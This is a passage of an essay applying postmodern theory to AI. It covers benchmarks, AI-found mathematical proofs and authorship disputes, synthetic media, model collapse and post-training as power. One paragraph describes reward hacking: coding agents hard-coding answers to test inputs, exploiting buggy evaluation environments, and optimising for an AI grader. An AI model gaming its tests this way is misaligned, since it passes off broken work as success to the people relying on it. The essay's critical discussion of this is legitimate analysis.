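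Rouvroy herself later put more weight on this in a conversation with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, stressing that raw data are not simply given and that data scientists work hard to clean them and strip away their context. In the benefit files, "household", "income" and "partner" all have legal definitions that legislators argued over. A couple who live apart for part of the week may count as one household or two, and that can decide whether the software flags a fraud.

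## Judging knowledge by its performance

A welfare agency that buys a fraud-detection model will want to know how much fraud it catches, and may not care whether anyone learns why people commit fraud. In *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), a report for the university council of Quebec, Lyotard argued that governments, companies and universities were starting to judge all knowledge this way.

### Lyotard's argument

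Lyotard thought that scientists need authority to decide which statements count as science, just as lawmakers need authority to make laws. He called the process that gives scientists and lawmakers this authority legitimation. Metanarratives used to provide legitimation for science. In the French metanarrative, science helps the people to free themselves. In the German one, which shaped the University of Berlin, every branch of learning adds to the growing self-understanding of a single spirit.

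Lyotard argued that science itself had discredited both stories, because neither meets the standards that scientists apply to everything else. He also pointed out that facts do not imply instructions. If a door is closed, it does not follow that anyone should open it. Physicists cannot prove from physics that a country ought to build a reactor, or even that physics is worth doing.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2020), in a review of *The Postmodern Condition*, thinks most of this is commonplace. He observes that Max Weber, Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper would all have accepted the gap between facts and instructions, and that accepting it casts no doubt on the reliability of science. He also objects that Lyotard discusses only France and Germany in detail, ignores Britain, and never asks whether American universities copied German philosophy along with German ways of organising research.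 This is a serious omission, because if British and American scientists mostly managed without a grand story, its collapse cannot explain why people there judge science by its results.

Lyotard's account of money is stronger. He defined performativity as getting the most output from the least input, and thought it had entered science through the cost of proof. Human senses are limited, so scientists need instruments, which cost money. Lyotard noted that Descartes was already asking for laboratory funds in the seventeenth century, and summed up the result as "No money, no proof". After the industrial revolution, companies found that better technology raised profits, and they spent some of those profits on research to improve it further. Fields that could not claim to improve anyone's performance lost their funding. Lyotard concluded that funders buy scientists and instruments "not to find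 truth, but to augment power". He added that governments and firms also fund basic research at a loss, hoping some of it will eventually pay off.

Knowledge becomes a commodity in the same process. Under the German ideal of *Bildung*, or self-cultivation, learning changed the learner. Once people can store knowledge in a machine, they can also sell it to someone whom it does not change. Lyotard imagined IBM putting data banks into orbit and asked who would decide which data were forbidden. The state might be just another customer. He therefore wrote that "the question of knowledge is now more than ever a question of government".

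Lyotard did not think efficiency could account for how science advances. A scientist can make a new move within the accepted rules, as a chess player does with an unexpected sacrifice, or can invent new rules and start a different game. He used the word paralogy for the search for moves that upset a consensus, and he valued it above agreement. But he also saw that an efficient system needs surprises and can profit from them, so an idea that challenges the consensus may later become a product.

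Lyotard ended *The Postmodern Condition* by arguing that computers could either bring total control in the name of performance or give ordinary groups the information they need to argue about the rules. He wrote that the way to get the second outcome was to "give the public free access to the memory and data banks".

### How a score comes to stand for an ability

A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Suppose a laboratory wants to measure reasoning and chooses competition mathematics, because a program can check the answers. A company whose model does well announces the score. Investors read the announcement, and rival companies assign more engineers to competition mathematics. After this happens a few times, people describe a high score as "strong reasoning", though nobody has checked whether the model reasons well about a lease or a medical history.

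The choice of test tasks narrows what counts as knowledge. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that testers favour tasks a program can mark as a success or a failure, and that models do much worse on the messier work inside AI companies. Lyotard had predicted something similar, that people would abandon any knowledge they could not translate into computer language. His prediction has not held up in that form, because language models learn from ordinary prose, but people now face a similar pressure to favour knowledge they can score.

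Evidence linking benchmark results to investment is more anecdotal. In June 2026 more than 150 mathematicians signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They objected to companies using particular mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning. Michael Harris, who co-wrote the declaration, said in The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities* that the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment. Later that year, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* treated benchmark results as good news for a stock market debut. Neither article shows how much weight investors give to the scores.

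A ranking depends on the choices of the people who design it. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, describes how the testing firm Artificial Analysis changed its index over one week. At the start, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61. Four days later the firm added some tests and dropped one that had become too easy, and the lead shrank to 57 against 55. Three days after that it added two more tests, and the models tied at 53. The firm had sensible reasons for each change, but a company could have advertised a clear lead at the start of the week and lost it by the end without any change to its model.

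For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A company can also choose which test to advertise. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it cited a professional-work benchmark on which Astra scored 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), that comparison used Astra's results on all 122 tasks and Fable's on only 113.

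Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation, so a hospital or a law firm can't use the results to decide which model to buy. The results do show that a model can lead a benchmark index and still fall short of what a particular employer expects of its staff. But Lyotard objected that usefulness had become the test of knowledge, and Epoch's more careful measurement of performance does not answer that objection.

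His remedy of opening data banks also has a problem here. If testers publish their questions, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores become much less informative. Artificial Analysis has therefore raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20 to 45 per cent, which means the public has to trust the firm's account of questions it cannot read.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

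On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the hardest and most important in mathematics. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents worked in parallel for 88 hours. The resulting paper was 166 pages long but, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, contained little of the explanation mathematicians normally give.

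Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration. Terence Tao posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object that AI companies have made solving problems the goal, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

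The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that someone had found some. Other mathematicians then learned from the proof by discussing and simplifying it for years, until a student could read it in a textbook. A machine can now supply the proof without anyone going through this process. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

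Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, gives a good example of what the climb is worth. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125  
7, 19, 37, 61  
12, 18, 24  
6, 6

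He found that taking repeated differences of the *n*th powers always ends in a row of the same number, *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He got nowhere near a proof and would have scored zero on a benchmark. But when teachers later introduced him to difference sequences and polynomials, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

Gowers declined to sign because he does not think understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the reverse. He places mathematicians all along this range, and did not want to tell many of them, himself included, that they had the wrong temperament.

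The medallists also say little about their own profession's part in this. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that in the economics of the field, the residue of mathematical work was mistaken for its product long before anyone trained an AI model. Mathematicians have long given honours and prizes to whoever proves a conjecture first, so the AI companies already had a misleading measure of mathematical achievement to use.

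### Lyotard and the medallists

Much of the declaration could illustrate *The Postmodern Condition*. Lyotard expected knowledge to become separate from any knower, and a long proof that no person worked out is about as separate as knowledge can get. The proof was also evidence of what OpenAI's models can do, though solving a different famous problem would probably have shown that just as well.

The medallists' positive case has much less in common with Lyotard's thinking. They describe their community as "a miniature version of humanity", joined by core values, and hope its ideas will eventually become tools that the whole population understands. They also want students to develop through their work. These are the ideals of emancipation and *Bildung*, which Lyotard thought had lost their authority. In a passage that Shalizi quotes, Lyotard says that replacing teachers with machines seems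 intolerable only to people who still believe in such ideals, and he would presumably have said the same about replacing mathematicians.

He may have declared the ideals dead too early. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). They chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of mathematicians, but they show that many people will still defend knowledge in these terms.

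Lyotard wrote that people can justify knowledge only from within their own practices, so mathematicians could also defend understanding as what counts in mathematics, without appealing to humanity. Shalizi thinks Lyotard equivocates here, because Lyotard also says that efficiency has taken over as the justification. A kinder reading is that Lyotard was describing the dominance of efficiency while hoping that practices would set their own standards. Even so, this defence has two weaknesses. Gowers's disagreement suggests that mathematicians do not share a single view of what counts, and a rule that holds only among mathematicians gives taxpayers no reason to pay for their work. The medallists do offer taxpayers a reason, but they appeal to performance when they argue that modern technology depends on mathematical tools.

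Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects the premise that understanding has a fixed meaning. In his reply, published in Proofs and Prompts, he points out that mathematicians have already accepted computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI systems produce, as they do with difficult human work. His employer has an interest in the matter, but his account of the history is sound. The medallists worry that fewer people may be willing to do this interpretation if all the recognition goes to whoever announces the result.

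### Correct proofs and bad proxies

Lyotard claimed that without money there is "no verification of statements and no truth". Computer-checked proofs show that this goes too far. A person or a model writes the argument in a formal language, and a small program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Anyone can rerun the program. A rich company cannot make an invalid step pass, and a theorem whose proof is valid follows from its axioms no matter who paid to find the proof. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they can do that by reading it carefully.

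Lyotard argues that a proof counts only because experts have agreed on the rules. He supports this with Kurt Gödel's theorem that arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute, and concludes that all formal systems have such limits. But Gödel's theorem covers only consistent systems that contain enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, and Alfred Tarski showed that every statement in elementary geometry can be proved or refuted from its axioms. In any case, agreeing on the rules of logic does not let experts choose which theorems follow from them.

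Money has more influence over which questions get answers. Few mathematicians could run thousands of agents for 88 hours, so whoever owns the computing power can decide which theorems to look for. Lyotard's more careful claim, that the wealthiest have the best *chance* of being right, still holds despite the objection.

AI researchers have their own version of the worry about proxies, and they did not need Lyotard to reach it. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A simple model shows why. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of real ability and a knack for that particular test, and that the two are independent and normally distributed across models. If ability has variance *V* and the knack has variance *K*, then

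expected lead in ability = lead in score × *V* / (*V* + *K*).

When *V* and *K* are equal, a model that scores 10 points above the mean is, on average, only 5 points above it in ability. If developers then compete on the test until *K* is three times *V*, a model with the same 10-point lead is, on average, only 2.5 points above the mean in ability.

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting the way someone measures success. If a developer rewards a coding agent for passing a set of tests, the agent might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, earning full marks for software that does not work. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI found test environments with bugs that let agents cheat, and agents with web access that could look up parts of the problem.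 In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains, as one user, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

The medallists use this technical vocabulary when they write of proxies and misalignment, and Hindustan Times quotes Tao as saying, "We've gotten too good at optimising". Goodhart's law is also more useful than Lyotard for diagnosing a bad benchmark, because it predicts when a score will mislead and suggests fixes, such as changing the test or hiding the questions.

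It does assume that somebody knows what the score is supposed to measure. An engineer who finds that an agent has cheated can say what working software would have looked like. But mathematicians who disagree about whether they want solutions or understanding cannot settle that with a better test, because they would first have to agree on what to test for.

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, suggests a practical compromise in *If math is more than proof* (2026), which is to give "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have received. This would reward some of the work that the medallists fear nobody will do, but it would also give academics a new measure to optimize for. Language models can write explanations too, so a hiring committee would have to distinguish explanations that help people understand from those that only make readers feel they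 have understood.

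## Text and images without an author or an original

Language models and image generators now produce text that nobody wrote and pictures of things that nobody saw. In "What Is an Author?", a 1969 lecture in Paris, Foucault asked why people need an author's name for some texts and not for others. A hiring committee, for example, has to know who wrote a good explanation if it wants to reward it. Baudrillard asked a related question about images, which people tend to trust because they assume that something stood in front of the camera.

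### The author function

Foucault pointed out that a private letter has a signatory and a contract has a guarantor, but nobody calls either person an author. He used "author function" to mean the rule by which a society assigns certain texts to a named person, gives that person rights over them and decides how others should read them. In his account, church and state first wanted a name on a book so that they could punish someone for it, and strict copyright followed only around 1800.

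Whether readers expect a text to have a named author has varied by field and period. Foucault wrote that medieval audiences enjoyed epics without asking who had composed them, but believed a medical text only if it carried a name such as Hippocrates. He thought this reversed in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when readers began to judge science by its methods and literature by its author. The historian Roger Chartier later objected that experimenters of that period still relied on the names of respectable witnesses to make readers trust their results.

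The phrase "the death of the author" comes from Roland Barthes, who argued in 1967 that a text is "a tissue of quotations" that its writer can only mix. People often credit it to Foucault, as the political commentator Debashis Chakrabarti does in The Telegraph India. Foucault was more cautious than Barthes. He thought it romantic to imagine stories circulating freely once the author had gone, and expected some other system of constraint to take the author's place.

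Chakrabarti thinks AI companies now own that system. A language model produces arguments that nobody holds. He argues that without a known writer, these arguments look neutral and expert, and readers have no one to hold to account. He concludes that the author's disappearance "liberates power from accountability".

Courts have had less trouble finding someone to blame. *Generative AI, Simulacra, and the Transformation of Media Production* (Konzack, 2025) describes how Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in a case against the airline Avianca, filed six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined Schwartz, a second lawyer and their firm $5,000. Lawyers have to sign what they file, so it didn't matter how the text had been produced. arXiv, where mathematicians and physicists post papers before review, has a similar rule. According to The Aperiodical, anyone who posts a paper there takes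 full responsibility for its contents, including errors and false references produced by an AI tool. Chakrabarti's complaint applies better to text that nobody has to sign, such as anonymous product reviews.

### Who signs a machine's proof

Foucault thought mathematics hardly needed authors. He wrote that a mathematician's name was "barely anything any longer but a manner of naming theorems". Michael Harris, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, quotes the remark in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, an essay on his blog Silicon Reckoner. But mathematicians still care about authorship, and they spent much of 2026 arguing about whose name should go on results that AI models had found.

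In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The paper listed "OpenAI" as its only author. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026), compared this with a paper on the Higgs boson that has "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line but lists nearly three thousand people at the end. He thought OpenAI should likewise name everyone who worked on the model. Anthropic soon announced its own disproof, and a reader of Fortnow's blog remarked that "Claude" was now an author too.

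In June the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* took the opposite position. Its signatories hold that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to automated systems, because AI may obscure "the collective human labor behind a result". OpenAI replied when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, saying that to claim human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how the proof came about. The company took responsibility for the proofs' correctness and credited the arguments to its system. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Harris quotes a fellow author of the declaration who called this "very clever and extremely political", because OpenAI's staff were taking "all responsibility and no credit".

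The modesty does look convenient, since OpenAI owns the system and praise for the system is also praise for a product. But the company has a point about honesty, and two prominent mathematicians agree with part of it. Harris reports that Timothy Gowers and Tom Hales declined to endorse the declaration partly because of its rule on authorship. Gowers imagines an AI that reads the literature, chooses its own problems and produces computer-checked solutions, and he sees nothing there for a human to take credit or responsibility for.

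Harris answers that no argument about machines can settle the matter, because a community decides what an author is and has changed its mind before. He cites the large physics collaborations, one of which in 1994 required anyone who wanted to be an author to work twelve hours a week. His own test is intention, so he would not call a pile of blocks the author of a proof it happened to spell out when it fell. But he says his view does not matter, because mathematicians will settle the question politically.

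He is right that no fact about a model determines whose name should go on a paper. But some facts should influence the decision, and an important one is whether readers have anyone to ask. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in four pages that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a formal proof of 17 million lines that he published. He said he had been "working with Claude". Entrevue's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof via AI* quotes Terence Tao as saying that absorbing the proof would take time, but that "at least" there was a human author to talk to.

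In October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers. Revue21's *Maths et IA* notes that no author had signed them. The company has since retracted some because of mistakes, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, so someone there evidently takes responsibility for them. But OpenAI could not fully explain its most famous paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the computer-checked version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written one. OpenAI's response, reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, was that its models had possibly found two distinct proofs, whereas a mathematician who had worked out the argument would know whether they had.

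The same result also led to a more familiar dispute, over credit. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had been doing closely related research. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge from the authorship because he worked for a competitor. If that allegation is true, the author line was still being used for the policing that Foucault described.

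Mathematicians may come to attach less importance to the byline. Abrishami (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*) found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August, and that 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and to hire people based on talks, discussions and oral examinations. A department that hired this way would still credit a named person, but for what she could explain face to face.

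### Images without an original

Baudrillard described the stages of the image in *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981). At first an image reflects a reality. It may then distort that reality, or hide the fact that there is none. In the last stage it has no relation to any reality and becomes, in words Konzack quotes, "its own pure simulacrum". Baudrillard called the resulting condition hyperreality, in which simulations influence what people take as real more than the things they once depicted do.

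Suppose a hotel posts a photograph of a room. Later the manager retouches it to make the room look bigger. A fraudster then posts a picture of a hotel that does not exist. Finally, an image generator trained on pictures of bedrooms produces thousands of sunlit bedrooms, and nobody asks where they are. Guests come to expect hotel rooms to look like these pictures, and owners redecorate to match. The pictures now shape the rooms, so a company that supplies them has some power over what counts as a good room, even if it has deceived no one about any particular room.

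Baudrillard would probably have resisted this framing. In *Forget Foucault* (1977), he argued that Foucault could describe power so well only because power was already a thing of the past. Critics who combine the two usually keep Baudrillard's account of images and Foucault's interest in who benefits.

Few examples reach the last stage. Konzack's example is "Unforgettable", the 1991 recording in which Natalie Cole sings a duet with her father, Nat King Cole, who had died decades earlier. The duet never took place, but he recorded the song in 1951 and she sang her own part, so the recording has two originals and only their singing together is invented. Most synthetic media mix the real and the invented in this way. A faked video of a politician is harmful because the politician exists and voters care what she really said, so it belongs among Baudrillard's distortions.

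Banerjee's *Into the Hyperreal* (2026) applies the theory to hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce in a confident style. Banerjee argues that a statement gains authority by being visible and sounding like its genre, and that corrections often become more material to circulate. This is a fair description of many arguments on social media, but it fails for Schwartz's invented cases. They sounded like real cases, and people exposed them by looking for them in the law reports. The correction held because people could consult the records and a judge had the power to fine him.

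#### Derrida and the next word

Derrida's account of language is the one that most resembles how a language model works. He argued that a sign has meaning only through its differences from other signs, and that following up one sign always leads to more signs, as looking up a word in a dictionary leads to more words to look up. His term for this, *différance*, combines the French for "differ" and "defer". In pretraining, a model learns which words tend to follow which, with no access to the things they name, yet it learns to use the words fluently. The cultural historian Kazys Varnelis therefore says that language models turn Derrida's theory into computation.

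The comparison is useful for anyone who thinks a word gets its meaning from a picture in the speaker's head. But Derrida was describing all language, including his own, so his theory cannot show that a model's sentences are less meaningful than a person's. Varnelis also writes that models treat scientific papers and conspiracy theories alike, "without privileging any". That is roughly true of a model that has only been pretrained, but developers then work hard to make it prefer some answers to others.

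### Whether generated text makes writing more alike

If synthetic material shapes people's sense of what is normal, people who write with AI should start to sound like one another. Several experimenters have tested this. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them see ideas from a language model first. Readers who did not know which stories had help rated the assisted ones as more creative, with the largest gains for the least creative writers. The assisted stories were also more similar to one another.

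In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about subjects such as food and festivals. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences. It tended to suggest pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday. The Indian participants who used it wrote more like the Americans, in both style and content. They also saved less time than the Americans because they had more to correct.

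No one ordered the Indian participants to write about pizza, and they could reject every suggestion. Foucault's idea of a norm fits this better than Baudrillard's simulacrum, since the suggestions presented one way of writing as the usual one and made any other slightly more work. The size of the effect outside a laboratory is harder to judge, because these were short tasks on set topics, and someone who has a week and something particular to say may use a model differently. The effect also depends on the model. Padmakumar and He (2024) found in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not with its untuned predecessor.

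#### Model collapse

The theory also seems to predict what happens when models learn from text that other models wrote, since they are then copying copies. Suppose 1 per cent of the sentences in a collection use a rare dialect word, and a developer trains a model on 100 of those sentences, chosen at random. The chance that none of the 100 contains the word is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the model never sees the word, it never writes it. A second model trained only on the first one's output cannot recover the word, and each further generation can lose other rare features of the text in the same way.

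In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a successor on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. For a while, commentators expected the same "model collapse" across the whole industry.

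The experiment depended on throwing most or all of the original text away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept it and added each generation's output to the pile. They worked out the consequences for a simple linear model. If the first generation has error *E*, then after *n* generations the error is

The error is *nE* if new data replace the old, and at most *E*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = *E* × π²/6 ≈ 1.64*E* if data accumulate.

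The difference arises because the *i*th generation makes up only 1/*i* of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the fit by about 1/*i* and adds about 1/*i*² to the squared error. When each new batch replaces the earlier data, its noise has full weight. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained language and image models.

Developers can also check synthetic data before using it. The Leiden Declaration points out that a computer can check formal proofs without human help, which gives companies "an effectively unlimited source of feedback" for training. Models trained on other models' output get worse when developers neither keep the original data nor check the synthetic data. Model collapse is also an odd illustration of Baudrillard, because his simulacra are more convincing than reality, while readers can easily see that a list of jackrabbits is not a passage about architecture.

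### Simulators and simulacrum levels

Some people who work on AI alignment use Baudrillard's vocabulary for their own purposes. In September 2022 a writer called Janus published "Simulators", an essay about what kind of thing a language model is. Earlier alignment theorists had expected an agent with goals, a genie that follows orders, or an oracle that answers questions. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, why Janus thought none of these fit. A user asked a model a question and got a stupid reply, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a clever one. The model was continuing a text rather than trying to answer, and the second text had a clever character in it.

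Janus called the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. Alexander adds that a chatbot trained with human feedback is the same simulator playing one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. He argues that when the assistant says it is a language model, the statement happens to be true, but the assistant is playing a part just as much as when it says it is Darth Vader.

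Baudrillard used "simulacrum" for an image that has lost its original, a loss he thought had happened to a whole society, whereas Janus uses it, with no sense of loss, for a character running on a machine, much as a weather system runs on the laws of physics. The new sense is more precise, and it helps safety researchers ask which character a prompt or a training method will bring out. It leaves out the media companies and consumers that Baudrillard was writing about. Alexander's essay is also out of date in one respect, because he expected pure text predictors to remain unlike agents however good they became. Developers have since trained models on long tasks with checkable results, and the systems people use now do pursue goals. He had allowed for this by warning that a simulator could successfully simulate an agent, and that the agent could be dangerous.

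The other borrowing, which has little to do with AI, comes from bloggers in the rationalist movement, an online community that overlaps heavily with AI safety. They turned the four stages of the image into four "simulacrum levels" of speech. A company might announce, "Our model is safe," at any of these levels. At level one, it says so because the tests went well. At level two, the tests went badly and it wants customers to believe otherwise. At level three, it means "we are one of the responsible companies", and everyone understands it that way. At level four, it says whatever will help it in the next round of negotiations, and no one expects the words to describe anything.

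This version concerns the motives of individual speakers, which had little interest for Baudrillard. It also assumes that honest people could return to level one, while Baudrillard offered no way back. Some readers in the movement complained that the levels rest on guesses about what speakers are thinking, and that hardly anyone had used them to predict anything.

### Signs that something can check

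The strongest claim that people draw from Baudrillard and Derrida is that language models produce signs without reference, so their sentences lead only to other sentences. This was a reasonable description of ChatGPT when it answered from memory and invented court cases. It is much less accurate for a system that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, because the model doesn't determine whether the program it wrote works.

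The content of the error message depends on what happened in the computer, just as the number on a thermometer depends on the temperature. A Derridean could rightly reply that the message is still just text, but a nurse also reads numbers, and this does not cut her off from her patients.

Systems that consult sources are a harder case. A chatbot that finds a hotel's website has done better than one that guesses, unless the pictures on the website came from an image generator. Then the chatbot has checked its synthetic text against synthetic images. Baudrillard's worry still applies here, because how well the chatbot's statements refer to the world depends on whether someone has been to the hotel.

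Computer-checked proofs complicate the thesis in a different way. The symbols in a formal proof refer only to other symbols, not to physical objects, so a loose reading of Baudrillard would make mathematics the purest simulacrum. But the checker still rejects a bad step, so people can't make the signs come out as they like, even without a physical referent. The weak point in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was the link between the code and the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. The paper described something other than what was in the code.

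### Whether AI has absorbed its critics

Chakrabarti is pessimistic about what this means for postmodernism. When Foucault questioned the author, authors had authority, and questioning them helped feminist and postcolonial writers to be heard. Now that companies produce authorless text in bulk, he argues, the same idea describes their business. "Critique becomes data," he writes, and a model can produce ironic or dissenting prose as easily as advertising. He wants critics to ask who owns the systems that produce the text.

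Varnelis views AI more favorably and criticizes its critics more harshly. He borrows the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea of the cynic, who knows what is wrong with an institution but keeps working for it. Museums and universities, he says, pay for work that exposes them and look better for having done so. He says that when AI arrived, critics had their argument ready and "knew what they would find before they looked". He considers many of their observations correct, but thinks people who hold postmodern theory as a doctrine can only confirm its categories.

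That is a fair warning against treating every webcam as a panopticon. Varnelis's claim that the exposé "succeeded by being absorbed" is harder to assess, because if critics whom institutions ignore have failed, and critics whom institutions listen to have been absorbed, nothing could count as a critic succeeding. A better test is whether anyone loses anything because of the criticism.

In the authorship dispute, for example, Harris used Foucault to argue that authorship is a political decision, and cited the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading publisher in computer science, as having already made one. The association requires every author to be an identifiable human who takes full responsibility for the work, and it does not allow collective authorship. OpenAI would therefore have to name people to publish any of its ten results in the association's journals, regardless of the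 respect it expresses for the Leiden Declaration. But OpenAI can also do without the journals, and it announced the results on its own website.

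## Training a model's values as an exercise of power

When a company trains a chatbot to be frank about one subject and guarded about another, the decision takes effect wherever people use the chatbot. Critics call this training an exercise of power, but they make two claims that are easily confused. The first is that training disciplines the model, as a school disciplines a pupil, and the second is that it governs the people who use the model. Either could be true without the other. A school textbook, for example, cannot be disciplined, yet it has a large effect on what children think is normal.

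### From a list of principles to a default answer

Companies call their work on a model after pretraining "post-training". In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed what five companies had published about six model families to find out who made the decisions.

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic wrote that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, and nearly all the developers started from these three aims. OpenAI's researchers used them in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The OpenAI researchers admitted that the aims reflected their own preferences and, by proxy, their employer's, and that the model followed a specific group of people rather than "human values" in general. Anthropic's researchers wrote that such questions should not be left to researchers alone, and suggested that an independent organisation might oversee them. By 2025, when it released GPT-5,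 OpenAI simply said that it had trained its models to follow OpenAI's safety policies.

Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict, as when someone asks what dose of a painkiller is fatal. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished model. Anthropic collected ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness separately and adjusted the balance afterwards. Chalkidis found that developers rarely explain how they rank the aims.

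OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate InstructGPT's answers. More than half lived in Southeast Asia and 17 per cent in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had been to university. Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States, and 68 per cent were white. These groups are small and unusual, but how a company manages its raters may matter more than where they live. OpenAI chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) cites research in which raters put what they took to be the client's expectations ahead of their own views. A contractor in Manila whose job is to predict what researchers in San Francisco would prefer adds very little local perspective to the model.

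Anthropic mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It then discarded every comparison in which the rater had only the weakest preference, so the model learned nothing from the choices raters found closest. Both companies have published much less about the raters for their later models.

Training then turns a majority into a norm. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one. Under the usual formula for reward models, the cautious answer's score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405 points, higher. If the next stage of training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of the cautious answer by

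e^(0.405/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1. The trained model gives the cautious answer 98 per cent of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the blunt one. Real training is messier than this, but Peter and Devlin cite several studies in which RLHF made a model's output less varied.

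Users stop seeing the blunt answer without anyone having to forbid it, and they see the cautious one in every product that other firms build on the same model. Public institutions are among the customers. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because of the company's claims about its training method, which no independent body had evaluated. They also worry that replacing human raters with AI models that apply written principles, as developers now do, leaves fewer points at which anyone could object.

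### Whether a model can be disciplined

InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each request. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, and the training program used each pair to determine which answer to move towards. This process closely resembles Foucault's examination, with its constant ranking and correction. D'Amato (2024), in *ChatGPT*, accepts the comparison and describes these stages of training as disciplinary techniques that instil norms.

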